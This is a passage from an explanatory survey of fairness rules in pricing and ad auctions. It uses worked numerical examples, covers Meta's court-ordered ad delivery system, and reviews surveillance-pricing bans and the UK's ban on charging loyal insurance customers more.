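The table also shows that halving the gap is harder to learn than closing it completely, because full parity leaves the seller only one price to find. A fixed limit in money is easier too, because the seller knows from the start how far apart its prices can be. Cohen, Miao and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Pricing with Fairness Constraints*, study limits on the gap between groups combined with limits on how much each group's price can vary over time, and find an algorithm with close to the lowest possible regret. According to Chen and colleagues, regret under a fixed limit grows only as √T if demand follows a known type of formula. Knowing the type of formula should help with the fractional rule as well. If the seller in the running example knew that demand was linear, its sales at 64 and 74 would help it work out that the unrestricted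 prices are 60 and 80.

Chen and colleagues defend the fractional rule because a regulator can apply the same fraction to every product, whereas a sensible limit in money differs between a book and a car. A limit set as a percentage of the lower price would also work for every product, and the seller could obey it without learning anything about demand. They prefer the fraction because it reflects what the rule costs the seller, but the seller learns slowly under this rule because it needs that same information.

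A seller can't follow a rule that equalizes purchase shares before it knows what those shares are. Chen and colleagues therefore let the seller break the rule at first, but they add a penalty to its regret that grows with the size of the violation. Regret again grows as T^(4/5).

### Random prices

A seller can sometimes earn more under a parity rule by drawing prices at random. Xu, Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Doubly Fair Dynamic Pricing*, require two groups to have the same average offered price and the same average accepted price, which is the average price among people who buy. If each group gets a single fixed price, the seller can satisfy both rules only by charging everyone the same.

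In their example, 30% of customers belong to group 1 and 70% to group 2, the product costs nothing to supply, and the seller can choose from three prices.

| Price | Share of group 1 who buy | Share of group 2 who buy | Revenue per customer if everyone pays this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.625 | 60% | 80% | $0.463 |
| $0.70 | 50% | 80% | $0.497 |
| $1 | 50% | 50% | $0.500 |

With no fairness rule, the seller would charge group 1 $1 and group 2 $0.70, and earn $0.542 per customer. The best single price is $1, which earns $0.500. Suppose the seller instead offers each member of group 1 a price of $0.625 with probability 20/29 and $1 with probability 9/29. It offers each member of group 2 $0.70 with probability 25/29 and $1 with probability 4/29. The average offer is about $0.741 in both groups. In group 1, 56.9% buy, and in group 2, 75.9% buy. Buyers in both groups pay $0.727 on average.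 Revenue is $0.510 per customer, so randomizing prices recovers about a quarter of what the seller loses by charging everyone $1. Customers also do better than under the single price, because nobody pays more than $1 and most pay less.

A seller that doesn't know demand can learn which lottery to use. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues considers only lotteries with equal average offers, a condition it can check without sales data. It tries a few promising lotteries, discards those that are clearly unfair or unprofitable, and repeats this in rounds that double in length. Regret and the accumulated gap between the average accepted prices both grow as √T. Xu and colleagues prove that neither can grow more slowly without the other growing faster. However, the calculations become very slow as the list of possible prices gets longer.

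Xu and colleagues suggest using random discounts or coupons, but they didn't ask customers whether that would seem fair. Other evidence suggests that many would object. Amazon set its DVD prices at random and still had to refund customers. In Leibbrandt's experiment, people bought less often when they saw that someone else was offered a lower price. Customers compare their price with another person's, and few would ever see a group average.

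A coupon could be more acceptable, because people prefer discounts to surcharges and the regular price would be no higher than before. But in this example, 31% of group 1 would pay the full $1, compared with 14% of group 2. If the groups were women and men, the seller would have to explain why women were more than twice as likely to miss out on the coupon. The women who did win would get a bigger discount, but that probably wouldn't satisfy the others. A lottery with the same odds and prices for everyone would be easier to defend, but the seller would lose the extra revenue that comes from treating the groups differently.

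### Limiting price differences between individuals

*Utility fairness*, which ties the gap between two customers' prices to the gap in how much they want the product, also reduces revenue. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* gives a formula for the loss when demand is linear and known.

Write *u* for how much a customer wants the product, measured by her chance of buying at a price of zero. Suppose everyone's chance of buying falls equally fast as the price rises, and the product costs nothing to supply. With no rule, the best price rises in a straight line with *u*. If the rule allows only a fraction *x* of that slope, the seller loses a share of its revenue equal to

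(1 − x)² × Var(u)/E[u²],

where Var(u) is the variance of *u* and E[u²] is the average of its square. The seller's best response is to pull every price towards the middle. The lost revenue grows with the square of how far it has to pull them, which explains the squared term.

In the earlier example of two equally large groups with demand of 0.8 − 0.01p and 1 − 0.01p, the best prices are 40 and 50. The variance of *u* is 0.01 and the average of *u*² is 0.82, so a complete ban on price differences costs 1.2% of revenue. If the rule allows half the slope, the prices are 42.5 and 47.5 and the cost is 0.3%. The cost rises when the groups differ more. If the first group's demand were 0.5 − 0.01p, a complete ban would cost 10% of revenue.

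When the seller has to learn demand, regret under utility fairness grows as T^(2/3), or about 10,000 units for a million customers, ignoring constant factors. Regret grows more slowly without a fairness rule and faster under the fractional rule on group prices.

### Changing the prediction or the price

In the simulations by Elmachtoub and colleagues, price parity cost the seller more when it restricted the demand model than when it restricted only the prices. A firm might still restrict the model if its pricing software is a black box or its sales staff work on commission, because the rule then doesn't have to be built into the software or explained to the staff. Restricting only the prices, however, lets the firm change the fairness level without estimating demand again.

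Elmachtoub and colleagues find that whether the seller restricts the prices or the demand model also affects who gains. Suppose the seller in the running example has plenty of sales data, has charged both groups similar prices in the past, and must halve the price gap. If it restricts only the prices, it charges 64.2 and 74.2. If it restricts the demand model, its estimates must lead to prices 10 apart. The best price is (b + c)/2, so the estimated highest valuations must be 20 apart, although the true ones are 40 apart. The estimates that best fit the data under this restriction are about 106 and 126, which give prices of 63 and 73.

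Both groups therefore pay about 1.2 less than they would if the seller restricted only its prices. The seller loses about 440 instead of 417, and consumer surplus rises by about 2,000 instead of 1,000. The results differ because restricting only prices means choosing the prices that cost the seller least, while the other method uses the estimates that fit past sales best.

A demand rule has the opposite effect in this example. To sell to equal shares of both groups, a seller that restricts its prices charges 58.3 and 81.7, and one that restricts its model charges about 59.1 and 82.8. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that applying either rule to a small degree has these effects when the groups are of equal size and have faced similar prices. The effects can reverse with other data.

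They also tested both approaches on 1,151 people from the Swedish vaccine survey, divided into low-income and high-income groups. They replaced the survey answers with simulated ones so they would know the true demand. The table shows how profit, consumer surplus and social welfare changed when the seller had to satisfy each rule in full.

| Rule | What the seller restricts | Profit | Consumer surplus | Social welfare |
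|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average prices | Prices | −0.04% | −0.05% | −0.05% |
| Equal average prices | Demand model | −0.7% | +6.9% | +2.7% |
| Equal purchase rates | Prices | −0.4% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| Equal purchase rates | Demand model | −6.9% | +11.3% | +1.3% |
| Minimum chance of buying | Prices | −0.9% | +4.3% | +1.4% |
| Minimum chance of buying | Demand model | −43% | +113% | +27% |
| Equal prediction errors | Demand model | −0.4% | −8.1% | −3.8% |

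Requiring equal prediction errors across groups, a common aim in machine learning, left both the seller and its customers worse off. This requirement makes the model less accurate for the group it predicts better, without ensuring lower prices.

Restricting the model to equalize purchase rates had erratic results. Closing the whole gap raised consumer surplus by 11.3%, but closing 40% of it cut consumer surplus by 43% and profit by 11%. The model also failed to equalize the rates exactly among customers it hadn't been trained on. Restricting the prices instead was much safer, as neither profit nor consumer surplus ever fell by more than half a percent.

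When the rule required equal average prices, restricting the model gave customers a clear gain at a small cost to the seller. But a seller that can choose how to comply has little reason to restrict its model, because adjusting the prices costs less. One exception is a seller with little data, because moving the two groups' estimates closer together can reduce random error and occasionally raise profit. In other cases, a regulator would have to dictate how firms estimate demand to secure the gain for customers, and that is much harder to inspect than a list of prices.

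## Fairness rules in auctions

A seller that posts prices has to estimate what people would pay, and it loses money while it learns. In an auction, buyers partly reveal what they would pay through their bids. Governments auction timber and radio spectrum, and online platforms run an auction each time a user loads a page to decide which advertisement to show. In most of these ad auctions, the advertiser states a budget and a target audience, and the platform's software works out a bid for each person.

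### How an auction sets a price

In a *first-price* auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. If she values the item at 90 and bids 90, she gains nothing by winning, so she bids less. How much less depends on what she expects others to bid. In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 90 and 75, the winner pays 75. She can safely bid her true valuation, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Economists call an auction with this property *truthful*. A *reserve price* is the lowest amount the seller will accept. With a reserve of 80, the same winner would pay 80, and if nobody bid that much, the seller would keep the item.

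In 1981 Roger Myerson found the truthful auction that earns the most from a single item, assuming the seller knows how each bidder's valuation is distributed. Kuo, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *ProportionNet*, note that theorists have made little progress on the same problem for several items. Myerson's auction converts each bidder's valuation *v* into a *virtual value*,

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

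where F(v) is the probability that a member of the bidder's group has a valuation below *v*, and f(v) is the probability density at *v*. The virtual value is the extra revenue from selling to people with that valuation, after subtracting what the seller loses by charging less to those who would have paid more. In the running example it is 2v − 100 for group A and 2v − 140 for group B.

Suppose one bidder from each group competes for a single item that costs the seller 20. The seller should sell only to a bidder whose virtual value is at least 20, so the reserves are 60 for A and 80 for B, the same as the most profitable posted prices. If both bidders clear their reserves, A's bidder wins unless B's bidder values the item at over 20 more. A bid of 75 from A, with a virtual value of 50, therefore beats a bid of 90 from B, with a virtual value of 40. The winner pays 70, the lowest bid that would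 still have won.

The seller favours the weaker bidder because this forces the stronger one to pay more. Its profit averages 36.4 per item. If it has to apply the same rules to both bidders, it earns 34.4, or 5.4% less, from a second-price auction with the best common reserve price, 70. Equal rules also widen the gap between the bidders' chances of winning, which fall from 29% to 18% for the bidder from A and rise from 37% to 47% for the bidder from B.

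Many people dislike auctions for everyday goods even when everyone faces the same rules. In the Canadian surveys, 74% objected to the Christmas doll auction, but only 21% did when the money went to UNICEF. In another question, 64% thought it unfair for an employer to ask four equally qualified candidates for the lowest salary they would accept and hire whoever asks for the least. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people object because the competition benefits the firm. The doll result fits dual entitlement, since the buyer pays more than usual although the doll cost the shop nothing extra. The surveys are weaker evidence about auctions where companies bid for timber or advertising space, because these goods have no usual fixed price to compare with.

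### Fairness between bidders

An auction can be unfair to bidders if they have unequal chances of winning or pay unequal prices. In an ad auction, where companies bid for people's attention, the outcome can also be unfair to those people, for example if a job ad reaches only men. Kuo and colleagues point out that most research on fair auctions concerns the bidders.

Governments often favour certain bidders, such as small firms or firms whose owners belong to disadvantaged groups. One method is a subsidy, or *bidding credit*, which makes a favoured bid count for more than its face value. Another is a *set-aside*, which reserves some items for the favoured group.

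A credit can raise the seller's profit. In the running example, Myerson's auction is the same as a second-price auction with a reserve of 80 and a credit of 20 for group A. A bid of 75 from A counts as 95 and beats a bid of 90, and the bidder pays 70, which is 90 minus the credit. The credit raises profit by 5.7% compared with using the same rules for both groups.

To give group A the same 29% chance of winning through a set-aside, the seller would have to reserve about 48% of its items for A and sell the rest under common rules. With only one bidder from A, it would earn 16 on average from each reserved item, and its overall profit would be 25% lower than if it sold every item under common rules. More bidders from A would reduce the loss, because they would compete with one another.

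*Equitable Auctions* (Finster, Loiseau and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Athey, Coey and Levin of US Forest Service timber auctions, which found that set-asides for small bidders reduced both revenue and efficiency, while subsidies could raise revenue and small bidders' profits at little cost. It also cites a model by Pai and Vohra in which the best way to favour a target group is a subsidy, either the same for everyone in the group or varying with the bidder's valuation.

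A subsidy doesn't guarantee that the favoured group wins anything in a particular auction. Wang, Koçyiğit and Rujeerapaiboon (2025), in *Equitable Auction Design with Provable Regret Guarantees*, study a stricter rule. Whatever the bids, the favoured group must receive at least γ times as much of the item as everyone else combined. If the seller can't divide the item, the rule applies to the groups' probabilities of winning. The Biden administration's 2025 target of awarding 15% of federal procurement spending to small disadvantaged businesses corresponds to a γ of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18.

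If a seller under the 15% rule knew that the best favoured bidder valued the item at 75 and the best bidder overall valued it at 90, it would sell 15% of the item to the first and 85% to the second. It would collect 87.75, which is 2.5% less than the 90 it could collect without the rule. If a favoured bidder had the highest valuation, she would get the whole item and the rule would cost the seller nothing.

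A real seller doesn't know the valuations, and a government that holds few auctions has little data for estimating them. Wang and colleagues therefore design an auction that requires knowing only the highest valuation each bidder could have. Its regret is the revenue it loses compared with a seller who knew every valuation, measured in one auction rather than over repeated rounds as for a learning algorithm. If the highest possible valuation is the same for every bidder, the worst regret is less than 1.31 times the lowest that any auction could guarantee, whatever γ is. The auction works as a set-aside, and favoured bidders pay no more per unit than the others. In simulations, it did better than an auction based on estimated valuations when the estimates were inaccurate, but worse when they were accurate.

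Pai and Vohra reach a different answer from Wang and colleagues partly because the two papers use different fairness rules. Pai and Vohra require the favoured group to win often enough on average, which a subsidy can achieve. A guarantee in every auction requires a set-aside.

A rule can also equalize the benefit each group receives. In *Balancing Efficiency with Equality*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider auctions for car licences in several Asian cities, where richer residents outbid poorer ones. They limit the difference between the groups' expected benefits, which they define as the winner's valuation times the chance of winning. If the highest valuations in two groups are 75 and 90, the seller could equalize the expected benefits by choosing the first group with a probability of 54.5% and the second with 45.5%, then holding a second-price auction within the chosen group.

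This simple version isn't truthful, because a top bidder can raise her group's chances by bidding less. Jia and colleagues fix this by splitting the bidders at random. The bids of one half determine each group's chances, and only bidders in the other half can win a licence. In tests on artificial data, the auction narrowed the gap between groups without losing much revenue.

Finster and colleagues keep the same winners and change only what those winners pay. If a seller has two identical items and three bidders value them at 100, 80 and 60, charging both winners 60 gives them surpluses (value minus price) of 40 and 20. When bidders' valuations depend only on their own tastes or needs, making each winner pay her own bid usually brings the surpluses closer together. When the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody is sure how much, a single price gives every winner the same surplus. The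 September 2026 version of the paper also gives a payment rule that equalizes the winners' surpluses without reducing expected revenue.

### Why a job ad may reach mostly men

Suppose 100 men and 100 women visit a website, each sees one ad, and winning advertisers pay their bids. A job advertiser bids 1.00 for every visitor. A clothing advertiser bids 1.50 for each woman and nothing for men. The job advertiser wins the auctions for men and the clothing advertiser wins the auctions for women, so no woman sees the job ad even though its advertiser bid the same for everyone. The platform earns 100 + 150 = 250.

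If the job ad's audience must be half women, the platform earns the most by showing the job ad to everybody and the clothing ad to nobody. It then earns 200, which is 20% less than without the rule. If only 40% of the audience must be women, the job ad reaches 100 men and about 67 women, and the platform earns about 217, or 13% less.

| Clothing bid | No rule | At least 40% women | Half women |
|---|---|---|---|
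| 1.05 | 205 | 201.7 (−1.6%) | 200 (−2.4%) |
| 1.50 | 250 | 216.7 (−13%) | 200 (−20%) |
| 2.20 | 320 | 240 (−25%) | 220 (−31%) |

The cost depends on how much more the rival bids. At a rival bid of 1.05, an equal audience costs the platform 2.4%. At 2.20, the platform would earn 200 by showing the job ad to everybody and 220 by showing only the clothing ad, so it does better to drop the job ad. The job ad's audience is then balanced because nobody sees it. Similarly, a strict parity rule can make a seller with posted prices give up on the poorer group.

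*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) describes an ad for science and technology careers that its sponsors designed to be gender-neutral. Facebook showed it to 20% more men than women, although 52% of its users were women. An earlier study of the ad attributed the gap to competition among advertisers, many of whom want to reach younger women and so bid up the price of showing them ads.

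The platform's predictions can also skew who sees an ad. Meta, which owns Facebook, ranks ads by multiplying the bid by the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and then adding a score for the ad's quality. If its software predicts that women are half as likely as men to click on a job ad, the same bid counts for half as much when the user is a woman.

Telling advertisers to bid equally for both groups wouldn't help, and it can make a balanced audience more expensive. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (Livni Navon, Peale and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an advertiser with $5 that wants equal numbers from two groups of 50. It can win 25 people in the first group and 40 in the second for 10 cents each, while the others cost 40 cents or a dollar. If it can bid differently for each person, it reaches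 50 people by buying 25 from each group at 10 cents. If it has to make the same bid for everyone, any bid below a dollar wins more people from the cheaper group. It must therefore bid a dollar, pays 23.5 cents per person on average, and runs out of money after about 21 people.

### Adjusting the auction

Celis and colleagues designed an auction that maximizes the platform's revenue while keeping each ad's audience within set limits. For example, a job ad's audience might have to be at least 40% women, while a clothing ad's has no limit. The auction adds a fixed amount, or *shift*, to an advertiser's virtual value whenever the visitor belongs to a particular group. The advertiser with the highest total wins, provided its virtual value was high enough before the shift to justify a sale. The auction remains truthful.

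Suppose the auction adds a shift of 0.40 to the job advertiser's virtual value when the visitor is a woman. For one woman, the job advertiser's virtual value is 0.80 and the clothing advertiser's is 1.10, so the job ad wins by 1.20 to 1.10. For another, the virtual values are 0.80 and 1.30, so the clothing ad still wins. The job ad gains the women for whom the platform gives up the least revenue, so a constant shift is the cheapest way to change the audience. If the differences between the bids are spread fairly evenly, the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of women added, much like the cost of closing a price gap. In the fixed-bid example, adding each woman costs the same amount, so even a small change costs a lot.

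The right shifts are hard to calculate because a shift for one advertiser changes the other advertisers' audiences. Celis and colleagues solve this by alternating between choosing audience shares that would raise revenue and finding the shifts that produce those shares.

They tested the auction on about 20 million bids that advertisers placed on Yahoo's 1,000 most popular search keywords in 2002 and 2003. The data didn't identify men and women, so pairs of keywords with advertisers in common stood in for two groups of people. Of 14,380 pairs, they used the 3,282 with the most unbalanced audiences. When every advertiser had to win both keywords equally often, revenue was less than 5% lower than in Myerson's auction. The advertisers' shares of all the ads shown also changed little.

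This result shows that balance can cost little, but the test may understate the cost on a modern platform. Celis and colleagues first removed advertisers that won less than 5% of the auctions for a keyword, but an advertiser that rivals have almost shut out of one group, like the job advertiser above, would be the most expensive to balance. The bids are also more than 20 years old, and today's platforms bid separately for each person.

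Kuo and colleagues later trained neural networks to run auctions for several items at once, penalizing the networks for showing similar people very different ads or giving bidders a reason to lie. Livni Navon and colleagues doubted that platforms would adopt complicated new auctions, noting that Google had moved from second-price to first-price auctions partly for simplicity. They proposed leaving the auction unchanged and giving advertisers bidding software that aims for a balanced audience.

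### What Meta changed

Meta changed how it delivers ads after the US government sued it. According to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the June 2022 lawsuit alleged that Meta's algorithms used traits such as race and sex to decide who saw housing ads. Under the settlement, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also stopped using a tool that found audiences for housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

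*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system works. For each ad, Meta calculates each group's share of all recent ad views in the target audience and compares it with the group's share of the people who saw the ad. The *variance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each account for half of recent ad views in the target audience and a job ad reaches only men, the variance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. If 40% of the people who see the ad are women, the variance is 10%.

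When the variance is too high, the system applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the advertiser's bid to shift the audience. This resembles the shifts of Celis and colleagues, but the part of the system that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, not the user's race or sex. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

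The settlement required variance of at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race, among ads with at least 1,000 views. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported that a reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, had confirmed that the system met its targets. In one Guidehouse report the margins were small. Among ads with at least 300 views, 81.3% had variance of at most 10% by estimated race, against a target of 80.1%. Meta paid Guidehouse, which recalculated the results from figures Meta supplied.

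Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In all 18 tests that measured race, variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The comparison slightly favors Meta, because the researchers couldn't see its target shares and estimated them from the ads the system had already adjusted.

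The system also reduced the number of people each ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12%, so advertisers paid for the more balanced delivery. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad that normally reached more Black people and more women, both groups saw less of the ad.

Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement. It counts views rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. It also counts every ad equally, however many views the ad gets. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all views, so a platform could meet a target of 81% of ads by adjusting only the smaller ones, leaving most views unadjusted. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this.

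Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement didn't set targets. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair-product ad. Black people made up 60% to 65% of those who saw the ad without the system, 55% to 60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% when they labelled it as a housing ad. The test used only one ad, repeated three times, but it suggests that Meta applied the system much less strictly where the law didn't require it.

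Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. The reviewer's latest report on the department's case page dates from 2024, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since the oversight ended.

### Rules that drive bidders out

Advertisers can respond to a parity rule by leaving. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022) give examples in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*. In one of them, roughly, three advertisers have a budget of 1 each. A job advertiser values all the ad space shown to men at 1.5 and all the space shown to women at 0.4. One rival values the men's space at 5, and the other values the women's space at 5.

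Without a fairness rule, the price of the women's space is 1, and the rival that wants it buys all of it. The price of the men's space is 1.5, because the job advertiser will pay that much. The men's rival gets two thirds of it and the job advertiser gets one third. If a rule requires the job advertiser to buy equal shares of both spaces, it leaves the auction. The two spaces together are worth 1.9 to it, but they would cost at least 2, since each rival would spend its whole budget of 1. Neither men nor women then see the job ad. The men's rival gets all the men's space for the same total payment as before, and the platform's revenue falls from 2.5 to 2.

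Peysakhovich and colleagues, who worked at Meta, show that a platform can enforce many fairness rules through prices. For a parity rule, the platform taxes an advertiser's purchases from the group the ad reaches too often and subsidizes purchases from the other group by the same amount. It doesn't need to know what the ads are worth to advertisers, because it can raise the tax and subsidy while the audience is unbalanced and lower them if the ad starts reaching the other group too often. But the tax and subsidy cancel out for an advertiser that buys equally from both groups, so they don't make staying worthwhile for the job advertiser.

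A minimum level of exposure works better here. If job ads must get a third of the women's space, the price of that space rises to 1.5 and the platform gives the job advertiser a subsidy of 1.1, so the advertiser pays 0.4. The job ad then reaches a third of the men and a third of the women. The platform's revenue is about 2.63, more than without any rule, because the rivals still spend their whole budgets. The rival for the women's space loses, since its budget now buys two thirds of that space instead of all of it. If rivals could spend their money elsewhere, the platform would probably bear some of the loss too.

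Even a subsidy can hurt some of the advertisers it is meant to help. Peysakhovich and colleagues describe a market in which one subsidized advertiser mostly wants a different audience. The subsidy pushes rivals to compete for that audience, leaving the advertiser worse off.

Imana and colleagues suggest another safeguard, forbidding a fairness system from reducing the total number of times an ad appears. In the example with a clothing bid of 2.20, the platform would then have to show the job ad to at least 50 men and 50 women. It would earn 210, compared with 220 if it dropped the ad.

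## What laws require, and what happened when price gaps were banned

Meta's settlement was unusual because it set a numerical target for fairness. Most laws that affect price gaps regulate something easier to check, such as which traits or data a seller uses, what it tells customers, or how certain prices may differ. The table matches each kind of rule with the closest fairness definition.

| Rule | Example | Closest definition | Gaps it leaves |
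|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using a trait | Unisex insurance in the EU | Same price for the same recorded features | Gaps that arise through proxies |
| Ban on unjustified effects | US lending | Equal average prices among equally risky customers | Gaps the seller can justify |
| Ban on using personal data | New Jersey groceries | Price parity among shoppers in the same shop | Gaps between shops or over time, and exempt discounts |
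| Disclosure | New York's pricing label | None | All of them, if announced |
| Limit on the gap itself | UK home and motor insurance | Price parity between new and renewing customers | Gaps between brands and products |

None of these rules requires equal purchase rates or equal surplus, so none deals directly with people who can't afford the product.

### Discrimination law

The simplest discrimination laws forbid sellers from using a protected trait, such as race or sex, to set prices. US federal law does this for credit and housing, and state laws do it for many shops. New York and California also forbid charging different prices for substantially similar products because one is aimed at women and the other at men.

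A seller can comply by deleting the trait from its data, but that often leaves a price gap between groups, as in the example of the two districts. A stricter doctrine, *disparate impact*, can apply to such gaps. A lender may be liable for a policy that harms a protected group more than others, even unintentionally, unless the policy serves a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy couldn't meet. Charging more to borrowers who are more likely to default usually passes this test.

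Federal support for the disparate-impact doctrine has weakened in US lending. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to remove the doctrine from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending. Mortgage borrowers can still bring such cases themselves, whatever the agencies decide, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

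### Bans on using personal data

Newer US laws restrict the data a seller can use to set prices, whichever group the customer belongs to. *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, by EPIC, a privacy organisation that campaigns for these laws, lists bans in Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle. Maryland's ban applies to grocery stores.

New Jersey's governor signed the Fair Price Protection Act on 23 July 2026. According to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026), it forbids grocery prices based on personal data, whether sellers collect the data online or through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in their shops. Customers can sue. The state also put a one-year ban on installing new electronic shelf labels in shops, as PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports.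 These labels let a shop change prices within seconds, but they show everyone in the aisle the same price.

Seattle's ban became law in October 2026. New York's city council passed a broader one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5 (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). It covers prices that an algorithm sets using personal data, so that different customers see different prices for the same product. It applies online and in shops, and the city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The mayor has welcomed the bill. Under the city's charter, it becomes law without his signature unless he vetoes it within 30 days, by around 12 December.

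New York State's legislature passed its own ban in June 2026 but left digital price tags legal, according to Campbell (2026), *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 13 November, and Smalley reports that its supporters fear she will weaken it even if she signs it. In California, a lawmaker was still pushing for a ban in August, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*. Smalley's November list of states with bans did not include California.

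The US federal government has not banned personalized pricing. On 19 August 2026 the FTC proposed a statement on how it would use existing law against the practice, but the statement wouldn't by itself create a new prohibition. The FTC's October orders to nine companies only require information about how they set prices and workers' pay.

A ban on using personal data comes close to price parity, but only among customers of the same shop at the same time. If the seller in the running example had one shop in each district, it could keep its separate district prices without knowing anything about individual customers, and group B would still pay more on average. The ban also lets a seller raise everyone's price when demand rises. A grocery chain with no competitor in one town could keep charging more there, although most of the Canadians surveyed in the 1980s thought that unfair.

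If the ban does force the seller to charge a single price, members of group A pay more than before, and the seller might stop serving them if they are much poorer than its other customers.

Insurance regulators took a different approach years earlier. Insurers need personal data to estimate risk, so banning its use would make little sense. Instead, 20 US states restrict or prohibit pricing based on how likely a customer is to shop around, according to *Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026). An insurer there can use a driver's age to predict accidents but not to predict whether she'll accept a higher premium. This is harder to enforce than a ban on the data, because insurers can use the same data for both predictions.

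### The exemption for discounts

New York City's bill exempts discounts and rewards that are genuine and transparent, including loyalty programmes and discounts for students and veterans. These exemptions fit what people say they find fair, since student discounts and loyalty cards were the most popular practices in the Dutch survey.

But the exemption can preserve the price gap. The seller in the running example could post 80 for everyone and give group A 20 off, keeping its prices and profit the same as before the ban. Without the exemption, it would charge everyone about 68. Group B pays about 12 more because the law treats group A's lower price as a discount.

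Much depends on what counts as "transparent". Students can find out about a student discount and prove that they qualify. A coupon that software sends only to people who seem unlikely to buy otherwise is less transparent, because regular customers never learn of it. If regulators accept such coupons as genuine discounts, a seller can set a high list price and use coupons to personalize what each customer pays. Loyalty programmes raise the same problem, because they give a shop much of the purchase history it would need to do this.

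The UK insurance rule described below is stricter. It counts vouchers and other incentives as part of the price, so an insurer can't charge everyone the same premium and then give new customers a gift card.

Under EU law, a shop that advertises a price cut generally has to show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days, so it can't raise a price just before a sale to make the discount look bigger. The rule doesn't help if the list price has been too high for months.

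### Disclosure

New York State has a separate law that allows personalized prices but requires sellers to disclose them. Since November 2025, businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set her price have had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1,000. The law exempts insurers and many financial companies. Retailers challenged the law as compelled speech, and a federal judge dismissed their case shortly before the law took effect.

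Since May 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell customers when they personalize a price through automated decisions. They don't have to explain how they personalize it or say what other people pay. The duty doesn't cover dynamic pricing that doesn't use personal data.

Neither law comes close to meeting any of the fairness definitions, because a seller that displays the notice can keep any price gap it likes. Disclosure can narrow the gap only through customers' reactions. In Leibbrandt's laboratory experiment, sellers charged different prices much less often when customers could see both prices. But customers who see only the notice learn that somebody may be paying a different amount, not who pays more.

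A vague warning could still reduce the seller's profit. Suppose the seller in the running example keeps its prices of 60 and 80 and displays a label. Customers know there are two prices, 20 apart, but not which one they are paying. If everyone assumes an even chance of paying the higher price, the expected gap is 10. With the resentment strength of 0.25 used earlier, members of both groups act as if their price were 2.5 higher. The seller loses 25 sales in group A and about 18 in group B, and its profit falls from 41,714 to about 39,640, which is about 400 less than it would earn from a single price with no label.

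In this example the label drives away people who were getting the lower price, because they don't know they are getting it. A seller would have good reason to return to a single price or to tell group A about its discount. Real customers may react much less, especially once the same sentence appears in every app they use.

Researchers don't yet know whether New York's label has changed any prices. A study would need prices from before November 2025, and companies that personalize prices rarely publish them. The state also can't easily tell whether a seller that displays no label is breaking the law or isn't personalizing prices.

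### The UK ban on charging loyal customers more

The UK provides some of the best evidence of what happens when a regulator bans a price gap. British home and motor insurers used to offer new customers a low price and then raise it each year for people who renewed, a practice known as *price walking*. They used customers' characteristics to predict who was least likely to leave. In 2018, 6 million loyal customers would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk, according to Linklaters' *Measures to protect loyal home and motor insurance customers*.

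Since 1 January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK insurers, has required them to charge a renewing customer no more than they would charge an equivalent new one. The rule doesn't define "equivalent". An insurer can use any pricing model, as long as the model doesn't raise the price because a customer has stayed.

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) compared prices before and after the ban in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They work for the FCA, so the regulator was judging its own rule, but they had data that outsiders rarely get, covering roughly a tenth of customers' policies from 16 home and 13 motor insurers between 2019 and early 2024.

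| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 |
| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 |
| Motor, new customers | £458 | £569 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437 | £460 |

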